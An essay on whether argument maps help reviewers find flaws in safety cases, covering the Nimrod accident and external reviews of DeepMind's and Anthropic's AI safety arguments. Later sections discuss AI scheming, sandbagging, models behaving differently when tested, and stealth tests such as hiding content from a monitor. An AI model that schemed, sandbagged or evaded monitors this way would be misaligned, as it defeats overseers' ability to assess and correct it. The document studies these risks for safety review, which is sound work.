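Students had trouble applying the rules to their own maps. Twardy reports that they all knew the Rabbit Rule but probably broke it on any given map for the first half of the semester, because they filled in the missing premises in their heads. They also often drew premises that depend on each other as separate reasons, a confusion that Kialo's format encourages. Twardy adds that violations of the Rabbit Rule are much easier to see in somebody else's map. If so, developers shouldn't rely on having found the gaps in their own maps, and an outside reviewer is better placed to find them.

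### Reading a map that somebody else built

The study closest to the auditor's position is also one of the least encouraging. In *The evaluation of argument mapping as a learning tool*, Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart (2010) gave 400 undergraduates ten minutes to study an argument about whether computers can think, either as text or as a map in colour or black and white. The argument had either 30 or 50 statements. Map readers scored higher than text readers on memory but not on comprehension. The memory advantage did not depend on colour or size, but students found the larger argument harder to take in.

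The other two experiments that Dwyer and colleagues published in 2013 compared reading a map with reading text. Immediate recall was again better with maps. In the memory test, students saw a statement followed by "because" or "but" and had to supply the missing reason or objection, so they had to remember both the individual statements and how the argument fits together.

Memory is less important to an auditor, who can reread the safety case at any time. It may still help a little, since a reviewer who remembers an assumption from near the top of a GSN map is more likely to notice when a test report conflicts with it.

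The comprehension test was very different from an auditor's work. In the first of these two experiments, students read 12 statements and judged whether each was a reason for the central claim or an objection to it. Someone could answer all 12 correctly without noticing that a premise was false or that a conclusion went beyond its support. Comprehension scores, including the lack of improvement in the 2010 study, are therefore only weak evidence of whether maps help people find flaws.

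Dwyer and colleagues plausibly argue that maps should help because they show how statements connect, whereas a reader of prose has to connect statements from different paragraphs and pages while trying to remember them. By the same theory, maps may help less with safety cases, because switching attention between a diagram and a separate text also takes effort. For this reason, Dwyer and colleagues criticise diagrams that only give an overview of a text, and their own maps contained the whole argument. In a safety case, the evidence nodes point to long reports elsewhere, so the reviewer has to keep switching.

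The size of the argument could also matter. Even the larger version in the 2010 experiment had only 50 statements, far fewer than a 500-page safety case would have. A map of a case that size might save a reader far more searching than a map of a short argument, or it might be so large that the reader gets lost in it. Experts might need a map less than students do because they already know how such arguments usually go, but they might also make better use of one because they know what to look for. Experiments with students and short arguments can't settle these questions, and none of the experiments described here measured whether expert reviewers find more flaws in a long technical case with a map.

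Teachers are the people in this research who most resemble auditors, because they know the subject and look for mistakes in maps that other people have drawn. Twardy found that a map often showed exactly where a student had gone wrong, and that writing the initials of the broken rule was usually enough for the student to fix the problem. Cullen and colleagues also used maps to identify what students had misunderstood. These results are encouraging, but neither study measured whether teachers found more mistakes in maps than they would have found in essays. The teachers also had an easier job than an auditor, since they could compare the map with the original text and sometimes with a model answer.

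By 2018 Cullen and colleagues had started laboratory experiments on the effect of the diagram itself. Participants with no previous training learn argument analysis from either diagrams or prose. They then answer questions about the structure of short texts, with either a map or a matching verbal description in front of them. Because both groups get the same information and the same kind of task, a difference in their scores would be much easier to attribute to the diagram.

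In a similar experiment for auditors, researchers would plant flaws in a safety case and give it to experienced reviewers, either as a map or as a well-organised outline. They would count the flaws each reviewer found and the sound steps each wrongly rejected, and record how long the review took. They should plant several kinds of flaw, such as a gap in the logic, a misleading test result and a missing route to harm, because a map might help reviewers find the first but not the other two.

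## How a clear diagram can hide a weak safety argument

In an argument map, a box looks the same whether its claim is true or false, and an arrow looks the same whether or not the inference is justified. A tidy map can also make readers think somebody has already checked the argument. Most of what people know about these problems comes from accident inquiries, close readings of real safety cases and practitioners' experience.

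### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force (RAF) Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had most likely overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and reached a hot-air duct.

The aircraft did have a safety case. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence project team worked on it between 2001 and 2005, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. According to the Review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems handed over its work with 40% of the hazards still "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the fire risk from the duct, was in both groups.

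At the handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the work, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards were still open. The project team failed to read the reports carefully, and QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of them. The project team then classified hazard H73 as "Tolerable". Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident.

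The safety case also got basic facts about the aircraft wrong. *MASSC Issue 3*, the UK Military Aviation Authority's manual on safety cases, lists several errors:

- The safety case relied on a fire detection and suppression system in the area around the duct. There wasn't one.
- It assumed that the duct was in use only while the engines were starting. Crews routinely used it throughout the flight.
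- It relied on insulation to keep the surface of the duct cooler. The insulation had gaps, and some parts of the ducting had none.
- It put the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours. The fleet had 30 such leaks a year in 1988, and by 2006 there was one every fortnight.

People who flew or maintained the aircraft could have corrected most of these errors, but they had no part in writing the safety case, and very few knew it existed. The full safety case was available only on one computer terminal at a BAE Systems site.

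It is unclear whether anybody drew the Nimrod argument as a map, and none of these failings depends on the format. The accident is therefore good evidence of how safety cases fail, but not evidence that diagrams make them worse. Still, a map could easily have hidden the open hazards. Tim Kelly, who devised the four-stage review, warned about arguments like this one:

- Goal: All identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated.
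  - Solution: the hazard log.

This is correct GSN. A program would find no loops and no missing support, and a reviewer who looked only at the map would see a finished argument. If the hazard log were like Nimrod's, 40% of its entries would still be open. A map with a separate goal for each hazard would have shown more, because H73 would have needed its own evidence or an "undeveloped" mark. But the author decides how much detail to draw, so a reviewer has to open the log.

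### Arguing only for safety

Haddon-Cave found that the people who worked on the Nimrod safety case generally assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They saw the safety case as paperwork that recorded what they already believed.

GSN and CAE can encourage this way of thinking. The writer puts the conclusion at the top and then looks for support, and the basic notations don't require anyone to look for reasons against it. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, warned an audience of nuclear engineers that GSN can become a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which the answer drives the logic. He also emphasised that safety cases are "invaluable" when people use them properly.

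Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases". He also endorsed Kelly and John McDermid's suggestion that authors argue that the risks are controlled, not that the system is safe, and identify where more work is needed. The new name probably makes little difference on its own, since an author can argue just as selectively that the risks are controlled. Listing where more work is needed seems more useful, because an author who leaves the list empty is claiming that no more work is needed.

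### Missing hazards and separate branches

Safety cases commonly list the hazards and give each one its own branch. A list of three hazards produces three neat branches, and the shape of the map doesn't show whether there should have been a fourth. The usual claim that "all identified hazards have been mitigated" makes this worse, because it can be true even if the list leaves out the worst hazard.

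The Nimrod safety case missed an important hazard. A fuel valve was just forward of the bay that contained the hot duct, so leaking fuel could run back along the fuselage into the bay. The RAF already knew from earlier flights that fuel could escape from this valve during refuelling and re-enter the aircraft further back.

According to *MASSC Issue 3*, it is at least as likely as not that nothing on the aircraft failed in the technical sense. The valve and the duct probably both worked as designed. A map with one branch for the fuel system and another for the hot-air system could therefore have had sound evidence in both branches and still missed the danger of putting the two systems so close together.

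Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006), in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, found a similar gap in a real GSN argument. They chose three public safety cases that non-experts could follow, and two of the researchers independently marked every step they thought was faulty. One case was a preliminary study of whether the air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL could argue for the safety of its members' entire airspace. It contained two arguments, one based on geographic areas and the other on the rules for the whole airspace. Both reviewers noticed that neither argument covered what happens between areas, such as when a controller hands an aircraft over to a colleague in the next one.

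When an author splits a claim by area or by component, the map may leave out the most dangerous interaction between the parts. The author can expose this gap by adding a side claim, "the parts do not interact in a way that makes the whole unsafe", and would then need evidence for it.

Separate branches can also hide a shared cause. In the Nimrod review, the assumption that the aircraft was safe weakened BAE Systems' analysis, the project team's checks and QinetiQ's independent advice. The later checks also relied on reports that the people responsible had not read properly, or at all. A map with one branch for each of the three would have made them look like separate layers of protection.

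### Vague claims and missing warrants

Boxes are small, so authors write short claims, which can look more exact than they are. The top goal in both EUROCONTROL airspace arguments was "the airspace is safe", which leaves out how safe, for whom and under what conditions. An author can define these in context boxes, but a reviewer has to check that the definitions are there and that the rest of the argument uses them.

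*MASSC Issue 3* gives the example "All aircrew are qualified." This sounds precise, but it is false for most military units, because new arrivals still need training and training units have to fly with unqualified people. The manual recommends claiming instead that all aircrew are either qualified or under instruction by qualified instructors, which is longer but could be supported with evidence.

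A number can mislead in the same way. The leak rate of "once in a million flying hours" looks like a measurement, but the Nimrod fleet's leak records contradicted it. The rate seems to be an example of both "pseudo-precision" and ignoring available counter-evidence, two of the 33 fallacies in the taxonomy that Greenwell and colleagues developed from their survey.

Reviewers may not agree on which words are vague. The second EUROCONTROL safety case in the survey concerned a plan to reduce the vertical distance between aircraft so that more could use the same airspace. Each reviewer found two examples of ambiguous or misleading language in it, but not the same two.

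The most frequent fault in that safety case was support that didn't bear on the claim above it. One goal was that there was enough direct evidence that the design of the flight crew training was valid. It had four supporting premises, but only one was about validity. The others were that the planners had specified various parts of the training, which they could have done just as thoroughly for a bad course. On the map, all four have the same kind of arrow. The author would probably have noticed the problem if the notation had required a written warrant explaining why a specified course is valid.

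Greenwell and colleagues counted 16 faults of this type, but 15 of them were the same inference repeated. Maps make this repetition easy because an author can copy a branch and change the labels. A reviewer who has accepted the first copy may skim the others, and the repeated shape can look like a sign of consistency. Kelly similarly warned that organisations should be concerned when all their safety cases start to look the same, since the authors may be forcing the issues into a previously accepted structure.

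### Reviews that check the form

A reviewer can tell quickly whether a symbol is correct, but may need days to find out whether an evaluation measured the right thing. Reviewers may therefore be tempted to spend their time on the symbols, and maps can make this worse by giving them more symbols to check.

The problem is older than the current notations. Haddon-Cave criticised audits of military safety cases for examining the process and not the substance, and noted that Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had heard similar complaints. One witness, a former railway inspector, said that audits tended to follow paper trails and seldom assessed whether the safety case itself was adequate.

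*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* suggests that this is still common. It reports interviews with 19 practitioners, 16 of whom had worked as reviewers. All 19 used some form of review to gain confidence in a case, but only five described checking, at each step of the argument, whether the premises supported the conclusion. Participants who mentioned this method usually contrasted it with a less focused review of spelling, style or notation. Others may have checked the inferences without mentioning it, so five is probably a minimum. One participant was uncomfortable with how much people rely on peer review.

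Complexity can also discourage questions. Haddon-Cave said he had seen GSN drawings that were yards long, and warned that there is "false comfort in complexity". Kelly called the problem "the illusion of pictures", where people are dazzled by large, colourful, hyperlinked diagrams and become overconfident. This is plausible, but both were speaking from experience, and neither measured the effect.

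Even reviewers who concentrate on the reasoning miss a lot. In the EUROCONTROL case about the whole airspace, one reviewer found 10 faults and the other found 8, but only 4 faults were found by both. The second reviewer found 4 of the first reviewer's 10 faults, or 40%. If the second reviewer also found about 40% of all the faults, there would be roughly 20 in total, and the two reviewers together found 14. This estimate is very rough, because some faults are easier to find than others and the numbers are small. Still, when two careful reviewers have few findings in common, there is good reason to bring in a third.

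### Diagrams compared with text

The survey by Greenwell and colleagues is sometimes tempting to read as a comparison of formats, because the only prose argument did best:

| Safety case | What the reviewers read | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Joint list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced vertical separation | 9 pages of GSN | 15 | 18 | 29 |
| Whole airspace | 2 pages of GSN | 10 | 8 | 14 |
| Radioactive waste storage in Switzerland | 22 pages of bulleted prose | 3 | 0 | 2 |

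Both reviewers found the waste storage case the most compelling of the three. However, the survey wasn't designed to test formats, and the cases differed in subject, author and purpose. Both EUROCONTROL cases were preliminary and consisted mainly of text, which the reviewers left out to keep the work manageable, so some of the missing reasons may have been in that text. The results do at least show that using GSN doesn't prevent bad arguments.

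Holloway, in *Safety Case Notations* (2008), asked whether text could replace diagrams for people who find them confusing or unappealing, and admitted he was one of them. He rewrote a small GSN argument about a control system in five ways: ordinary prose, structured prose that names each claim and piece of evidence, an indented outline, a two-column proof, and nested brackets in the style of the programming language LISP. He did not test any of the versions on readers.

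In the version rewritten as ordinary prose, Holloway writes that the main protection system "was developed to the required IL 4", where IL means integrity level, a measure of how rigorously the developers worked. The word "required" adds a second claim, that the hazards call for level 4 and not higher. The outline version includes only the claim that the system reached level 4. In the proof version, the second claim has its own line and needs a reason, so a reviewer can see that the argument depends on both claims. This suggests that requiring a reason for every step may help more than choosing between pictures and words. A diagram could have the same requirement, as Assurance 2.0 does with side claims.

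Holloway expected safety engineers to settle on text as the main format, with diagrams in a supporting role, as in law and philosophy. This hasn't clearly happened. Of the 19 practitioners in the interview study, 11 had used both narrative text and structured notations such as GSN, six had used only structured notations, and two had used only text. Many of them valued the notations. One said that an assurance case had connected evidence otherwise spread over hundreds of pages. Four expressed negative views of them, including one who thought that context, solutions and packages distracted from the premises and the reasoning.

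These proportions may not be typical, because the researchers recruited people from their own professional networks. *I came, I saw, I certified* (Sivakumar, Belle and colleagues, 2024) says that GSN is very popular among researchers but that industry typically uses free text, which is easier to write because nobody has to learn a notation. It adds that free text can be ambiguous and hard to navigate.

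Only a controlled experiment could show which format exposes more flaws. Holloway wrote in 2008 that apparently nobody had done an adequate comparison of formats, because one would be very difficult to design. It would have to account for readers' preferences and for what each format is meant to make easier, and the researchers would have to decide whether it is worse to reject a good argument or to accept a bad one. Greenwell and colleagues planned controlled trials with students and engineers, but these were meant to test whether a list of fallacies helps reviewers, not whether diagrams do. *A Visual Notation for the Representation of Assurance Cases using SACM 2* proposes a newer type of diagram and leaves testing its benefits to future work. No later experiment comparing how well diagrams and prose expose flaws seems to be widely known, though one may exist.

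It is also uncertain how well safety cases work in any format. In a 2017 report for NASA, Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill reviewed the evidence for and against each claimed benefit separately. This is sensible, because a safety case could greatly help engineers organise their documents and still do little to help a regulator notice a missing hazard.

### Leveson's criticism and the opposite case

In 2011, Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made a more basic criticism of safety cases. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. Leveson thinks engineers should instead look for ways the system could be unsafe.

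Prose has the same faults, which is a fair reply to anyone who blames GSN for weak arguments. But it doesn't answer Leveson's objection, which is to the aim of the argument and applies equally to a diagram, a report or a spreadsheet.

A better reply is that reviewers can argue the opposite. They can add defeaters to the developer's map, or they can build a counter-case, a structured argument that the safety case does not justify the decision. For the Nimrod, a counter-case might have looked like this:

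- Claim: A fire could start next to the duct in flight, and the crew could not put it out.
  - Fuel can get into the bay. Evidence: reports from earlier refuelling flights.
  - The duct is hot during flight. Evidence: the crews' use of the air conditioning.
  - Nothing in the bay can suppress a fire. Evidence: an inspection of the aircraft.

This is much easier to write after the accident than before it. But anyone who had tried to support these three claims in 2004 would have had a reason to talk to the crews and look inside the aircraft, which the people who wrote the safety case apparently did not do. The example is also short enough that it would work equally well as a paragraph.

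Some evidence suggests that arguing the opposite case helps. Twelve of the 19 interviewed practitioners had used defeaters and generally found them valuable. One described an organisation that had written a safety case for every release of its product. When its staff first searched systematically for reasons to doubt the argument, they found about 25 problems they had not seen before, around 12 of which were hard to fix. This is a single anecdote, but it supports both Leveson's criticism and the reply to it, because the earlier safety cases had missed the problems and looking for doubts exposed them.

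The practice may have been uncommon when Greenwell and colleagues compiled their taxonomy in 2006. They left out fallacies about refuting an argument because refutations "seldom appear in safety cases". They also assumed that safety arguments contain no deliberate deception, which is hard to take for granted after the Nimrod handover. A reviewer who checks the text only for faulty reasoning won't find a hazard that the developer has chosen not to mention.

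Arguing against a safety case also takes different skills from writing one. Kelly thought organisations often had people who could build the argument but not people who could challenge it. The practitioners also pointed out that nobody has a clear rule for when to stop looking for defeaters. A developer can therefore end the search early and truthfully report that no known doubts remain.

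## What reviews of frontier safety cases have found

Outside reviewers have applied these methods to only a few real safety arguments about AI models. The most thorough published example is probably *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (April 2026), in which Barrett and colleagues used CAE and Assurance 2.0. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has reviewed several of Anthropic's safety arguments in ordinary prose. Both teams found serious weaknesses, so it is hard to tell how much the structured method contributed.

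### How the DeepMind review worked

Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months. Between them they knew about safety engineering, machine learning and AI evaluations, but some had never worked on a safety case. DeepMind clarified what it meant by the top claim before they started, and was able to comment on a draft near the end.

The team first studied CAE and Assurance 2.0. A week later, each member read DeepMind's paper alone and wrote down their doubts. The team then held a structured review, in which they checked the scope and logic of the argument, modelled the system, listed ways it could cause harm, weighed the evidence and built counter-cases. Following Leveson's recommendation, they tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy.

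Barrett and colleagues held DeepMind's safety case to the standard for a deployment decision, a demanding test for what may have been a research paper. They praised DeepMind for publishing its evaluations and for being unusually explicit about its argument and some of the argument's defeaters.

### The claim and the system

The top claim in DeepMind's diagram is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The text mostly argues for the narrower claim that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, and the abstract says only that it is "almost certainly incapable" of this. The reviewers understood that DeepMind chose the broad wording deliberately because it assumed oversight would prevent severe harm of any kind. Still, a reader who looked only at the diagram would come away with a stronger claim than the paper supports.

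DeepMind set no threshold for severe harm, so the reviewers set their own at losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" covered only DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs services that billions of people use.

DeepMind provided no model of the system either. The reviewers built one with eleven components, including the software that lets the language model act in several steps, its memory, its tools, the monitors, and the people who approve or stop its actions. They report that DeepMind tested only one of these components, the language model itself. The others could partly supply abilities the language model lacks. For example, a memory store could build up knowledge of the deployment over many sessions, and a series of harmless-looking steps could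 do damage without any one step setting off a monitor.

The reviewers then worked out four routes to severe harm in detail. In one, an engineer lets a coding agent change settings on systems close to live ones. A colleague approves the change without noticing the risk, and Google Cloud fails for customers such as hospitals and airlines. This requires neither stealth nor situational awareness. The scenario is a good objection to the claim in the diagram, but not to the narrower claim about scheming, because the agent isn't hiding anything.

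### Missing warrants and two counterexamples

When the reviewers checked the argument against CAE's rules, they found undefined terms, steps with no side claims to justify them, evidence attached directly to claims, and unresolved defeaters. They also objected to the branch that could rest on either of two parts, and recommended an argument that needs both.

The reviewers' published list has 20 defeaters, ten of which DeepMind had already named. The new ones include a mismatch between the diagram and the text, the possibility that the deployment supplies abilities the model lacks, and a pass mark for the awareness tests that the reviewers considered arbitrary. Much of the review therefore consisted of insisting that someone resolve the doubts DeepMind had listed. DeepMind said that these doubts were important but that the case would hold in the near future. It did not quantify the remaining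 risk or explain why that risk was acceptable.

Two labels in DeepMind's diagram described stronger support than the paper provided. The diagram listed "threat modelling and examples" as support for the claim that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers found no worked examples or formal threat modelling, only a short paragraph in which DeepMind said that oversight had historically been enough to stop all but the most skilled saboteurs. The diagram also listed "expert consensus" for the claim that severe harm requires at least basic situational awareness, but one of the two works DeepMind cited also describes alignment failures that require no situational awareness. The diagram helped the reviewers see which support to check, but they had to read the sources to find the problem.

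They also looked for counterexamples to the claim about human oversight, and relied mainly on two:

- In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. One estimate put the losses at $2 billion or more in the UK alone.
- In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. The firm lost over $460 million.

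In both the CrowdStrike and Knight Capital incidents, a single bad change got past ordinary controls without stealth. The CrowdStrike incident refutes the claim as DeepMind worded it. Knight Capital is a weaker example because its loss was less than half the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold.

Both incidents were accidents, so DeepMind could reasonably reply that deliberate sabotage is harder because the saboteur has to avoid suspicion. But DeepMind would then have to change the claim and find evidence for the new one. A misaligned model might also need only enough stealth to make one harmful change look like an ordinary mistake, which is far less stealth than the best humans are capable of.

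### Weighing the tests

Barrett and colleagues found that only two of the five stealth tests provided much support for DeepMind's claim. In one, the model had to cover up its subversive actions, and in the other it had to word forbidden content so that a monitor would miss it. Poor results on a third test, a long strategic task, could just as well mean that the model was bad at planning. In a fourth test, models swayed people's decisions 35–56% of the time without detection, which is, if anything, evidence against the claim.

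The reviewers counted about three distinct tests among the eleven awareness tests. Nine were versions of the same task, in which the model had to realise that it couldn't finish without changing a configuration file.

They concluded that the results were moderate evidence that the model could not reliably do these particular tasks. They considered the results only weak evidence for the claims that matter, which are that the model lacks top human-level stealth and basic awareness in deployment.

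Two members of the team did the formal weighing. They found the process valuable but the outputs "not directly useful", and the team recommends the exercise only if time permits. The close reading it required seems to have helped, since the point about the nine similar tests became part of a counter-case. A reviewer could probably get most of this benefit by asking what else might explain each test result, without assigning a category such as "moderate" or "weak".

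### The three counter-cases

Finally, the team built three arguments that the safety case did not justify its conclusion. The team did not argue in any of them that severe harm will happen.

The reviewers first argue that DeepMind's tests cannot establish that the model lacks these abilities. They give six separate arguments for this, and consider any one of them enough if it is strong. One is that DeepMind did nothing to rule out sandbagging. Another is that systems capable of severe harm typically need a failure probability of around one in a billion, which nobody can demonstrate by testing a system from the outside.

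The second counter-case concerns human oversight. AI systems can work faster than people and produce more than anyone can realistically check, and many copies of one model may share a fault. The reviewers also point out that if AI helps write the monitors and evaluations, a misaligned model could weaken the oversight of later models.

The third is that no set of tests on the finished model is enough. The developer also has to control changes between versions, protect the testing software from the model, give someone the authority to stop a deployment, and employ competent people in a culture that takes safety seriously. These demands are sensible, but no case based only on tests could meet them, so a reviewer could raise them without studying DeepMind's argument in detail.

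The team drew diagrams for two of the three counter-cases but left the diagrams out to save space. The paper presents all three counter-cases in easy-to-follow prose.

### What the first reading had already found

An appendix on the first, unstructured reading gives the best clue to what the method added. Barrett and colleagues write that many of their later points were "immediately evident" then, at least when they pooled everyone's notes. They could already see that the safety case was incomplete. Members with more experience of AI, evaluations and safety assurance spotted more of the problems.

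This suggests that much of what the review found came from experience and from having several independent readers. But the first reading is a poor baseline for reviewing without a method, because the team had studied CAE and Assurance 2.0 the week before. They may have noticed missing warrants because they had just learned to look for them.

The appendix doesn't reproduce the initial notes, so we can't tell exactly which findings came later. The eleven-component model, the worked-out routes to harm and the full counter-cases came from the structured stage. The checks on DeepMind's citations and the count of similar tests probably did too. Most of this is extra research that a team could have done with a plain checklist. The findings most clearly due to using CAE are the complaints about form, such as the missing side claims and the evidence with no argument attached.

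The structured review also left some things out. When the team went back to the initial notes, they found four significant points that they had never developed:

- DeepMind argued about whether the model could scheme, not whether it was inclined to.
- The argument treated scheming as something a model either can or cannot do, when the ability might be partial.
- A model doesn't need stealth if nobody is monitoring it effectively.
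- DeepMind called its case an inability argument, but its reliance on oversight made it look partly like a control argument, which says that safeguards would stop a capable model.

The team blames lack of time. Maps may also make the second point easy to miss, since each box contains a claim that is either true or false. Reviewers who use a structured method should therefore keep their first notes and reread them at the end, as this team did.

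The review had no control group, such as a second team reviewing the same case without CAE. Robin Bloomfield, who co-created Assurance 2.0, helped choose the methodology and write the paper. The review is good evidence that outsiders can find important problems in a few months, but weak evidence that the notation helped them.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's sabotage risk reports argue in prose that its models are unlikely to autonomously take harmful actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers Claude Opus 4.6. For each main claim, METR rated the quality of the reasoning and of the information, and stated whether it agreed.

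| | DeepMind review | METR, 2025 | METR, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | CAE, defeaters and counter-cases | Prose, with ratings of 16 claims | Prose, with ratings of 15 claims |
| Access | Public documents and brief contact | Unredacted drafts, an internal review, written answers and a staff interview | Unredacted report, a draft internal review and answers to over two dozen questions |
| Time | Three months | About ten weeks | About three weeks |
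| Verdict | Important gaps for a deployment decision | Agrees that the risk is low | Agrees that the risk is very low but not negligible |
| Changes by the developer | None described | METR's list fell from 23 issues to 12 | METR dropped eight issues after a revision |

Barrett and colleagues asked whether the argument met the standards of safety engineering, whereas METR mainly asked whether the conclusion was true, which it can be even if the argument is weak. In its second review, METR rated itself "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 could not hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's assessment, and found several other claims weak without more analysis. It still agreed about the overall risk, partly because the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident.

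Access to the developer made an obvious difference. In 2025, METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not pushed the model to make its written reasoning look harmless. Anthropic first answered that this pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. An outsider could not have found this from the published argument, whether it was a map or an essay.

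Reviewers have also found problems through careful reading. Anthropic's main evidence that Opus 4.6 could not replace a junior researcher was a staff survey in which none of 16 people thought it could do so within three months, even with better tools. METR compared this with Anthropic's longer document on the model and found that five of the 16 had originally thought such a replacement was likely or already possible. They changed their answers after Anthropic followed up, and METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them.

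Some of METR's complaints concern things that a map shows well. In 2025, METR could not tell which pieces of evidence were critical, meaning that the conclusion would change if they were wrong. In 2026, it asked Anthropic to separate two claims in one passage: that people would notice misalignment spreading between copies of the model, and that an unnoticed spread would not be catastrophic. METR also traced how doubts about the alignment assessment weakened the arguments on three of the eight routes to harm. It found those connections without a map, but a map with one shared node for the assessment would have made them visible from the start.

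METR's main disagreement in 2026 was about how much the alignment assessment could detect, partly because Opus 4.6 might recognise when it was being tested and behave differently. METR reached this objection without a diagram. Barrett and colleagues raised the related problem of sandbagging, but as one of many gaps in DeepMind's case.

As conditions of its access, METR signed a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could veto publication of the 2026 review. METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about Anthropic's training. It wants future agreements to allow only redactions. Barrett and colleagues worked from public documents, so they depended much less on DeepMind's cooperation.

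METR has also tested some of the safeguards directly. A staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring systems and found new vulnerabilities, none of which severely undermined the main claims about Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). In May, METR (2026) published another prose review, which assessed Anthropic's argument about the risks of automating AI research.

### The cyber inability template

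Safety engineers have also criticised the templates that AI researchers offer to developers. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), several of whom worked at the UK government's AI institute, used CAE to sketch how a developer could argue that a model is not capable enough to pose an unacceptable cyber risk. When they wrote it, they could still call new kinds of AI-enabled attack speculative.

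The argument goes from the overall risk to particular ways a model could help an attacker, then to test tasks, and finally to test results. One branch addresses whether the model could make a technical non-expert as good as a cybersecurity apprentice at finding weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The tests are puzzles in which the model must find a string hidden in a computer system. The argument also includes side claims that the puzzles are good stand-ins for real attacks and that the testers got the model's best performance. It has a separate claim about sandbagging, which DeepMind's later diagram lacks.

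Attacks of an unknown kind are a harder problem because nobody can design a test for them. Goemans and colleagues support the claim about these attacks directly with evidence that the developer monitors for new attacks, will revise the safety case if it finds one, and can take the system offline quickly. Feakins and colleagues object that there should be an argument connecting this evidence to the claim.

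Basic CAE permits the shortcut, but the objection is right in substance. To get from evidence about responding to an attack to the claim that the risk is acceptable, the developer would have to argue that it can notice and stop a new kind of attack before it does unacceptable damage. This is doubtful, as Goemans and colleagues admit in two defeaters: harm could happen faster than anyone can respond, and developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* put confidence in a similar chain of steps at 22% at best. A written warrant would have put the doubtful step in the main argument.

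Feakins and colleagues' more basic complaint is that AI researchers mostly write safety cases for the moment of deployment. Engineers consider an aircraft safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, and test flights are only part of the argument. An AI developer who only tests a finished model and finds nothing wrong has left out the argument from design decisions. The third counter-case against DeepMind makes a similar point. The comparison with aircraft has limits, though, because AI developers often discover what a model can do only after training it.

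Feakins and colleagues give an example in GSN whose top goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Below it are two dangers: a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals, and a model that helps people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each danger, the argument covers controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. A reviewer could see from this whether a developer had, for instance, filtered dangerous material out of the training data or relied entirely on blocking requests later.

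The lowest goals in the example rest directly on evidence, as GSN allows. A reviewer would still have to ask why a paper on data filtering is enough to show that this developer's filter works. The evidence comes from published research rather than from a particular model, so the example illustrates a layout and has not gone through a real review.

### Risk reports instead of safety cases

In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research proposes that companies publish reports compiling all the significant evidence about catastrophic risk. A report would include incidents, broken commitments, interviews with staff, and risks that the company cannot rule out. It would not have to reach a conclusion about the level of risk, and independent reviewers would check both the contents and the redactions.

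Greenblatt mainly argues that writing a safety case has bad "epistemic effects" because it puts researchers in the position of arguing that a model is safe. He thinks the effects are worse if the company would go ahead without a good case anyway, which he considers very likely. He also doubts that companies will write serious safety cases about the risks that worry him most. A commenter on the post thought a new name would do little to change what people write, since the incentives stay the same.

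Greenblatt considers a strong argument against risk reports, which is that developers should have to prove that their systems are safe, and a risk report seems to remove that requirement. Evidence of risk will be scarce, and companies can avoid looking for it. A report that finds "no compelling evidence for risks" sounds like permission to continue, whereas a failed safety case sounds like a reason to stop. Greenblatt agrees that the burden of proof belongs with developers, but he expects that they would write bad safety cases and that pointing this out would not lead to strong action.

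Feakins and colleagues reply that Greenblatt has described safety cases done badly. Safety engineers already call documents that exist only to approve a decision "paper safety", and they expect a proper safety case to be built from evidence about risks collected throughout development. On this view, a safety case should already contain much of what Greenblatt is asking for.

This is a fair account of what safety cases are for, but it only partly answers Greenblatt, who is predicting what companies will do under commercial pressure. The Nimrod safety case went wrong in an industry with far more experience of the method than frontier AI companies have, and these companies face at least as much pressure to release.

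The two proposals are also more similar than they sound. Anthropic calls its documents risk reports, but it uses them to argue for a conclusion about the level of risk, and METR reviewed the redactions much as Greenblatt suggests. Greenblatt accepts that developers should plausibly try to write a safety case, which others could then criticise inside the risk report. A map would then cover the developer's argument, and the rest of the report would include the incidents and interviews that the developer had no reason to put on the map.

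## AI that drafts, updates and criticises maps

The review of DeepMind's safety case took three months, and a developer may replace its model before such a review ends. A language model can draft a map, or list objections to one, within minutes. That speed is the appeal of an AI-maintained map, which a language model drafts, updates or annotates as the system and the evidence change.

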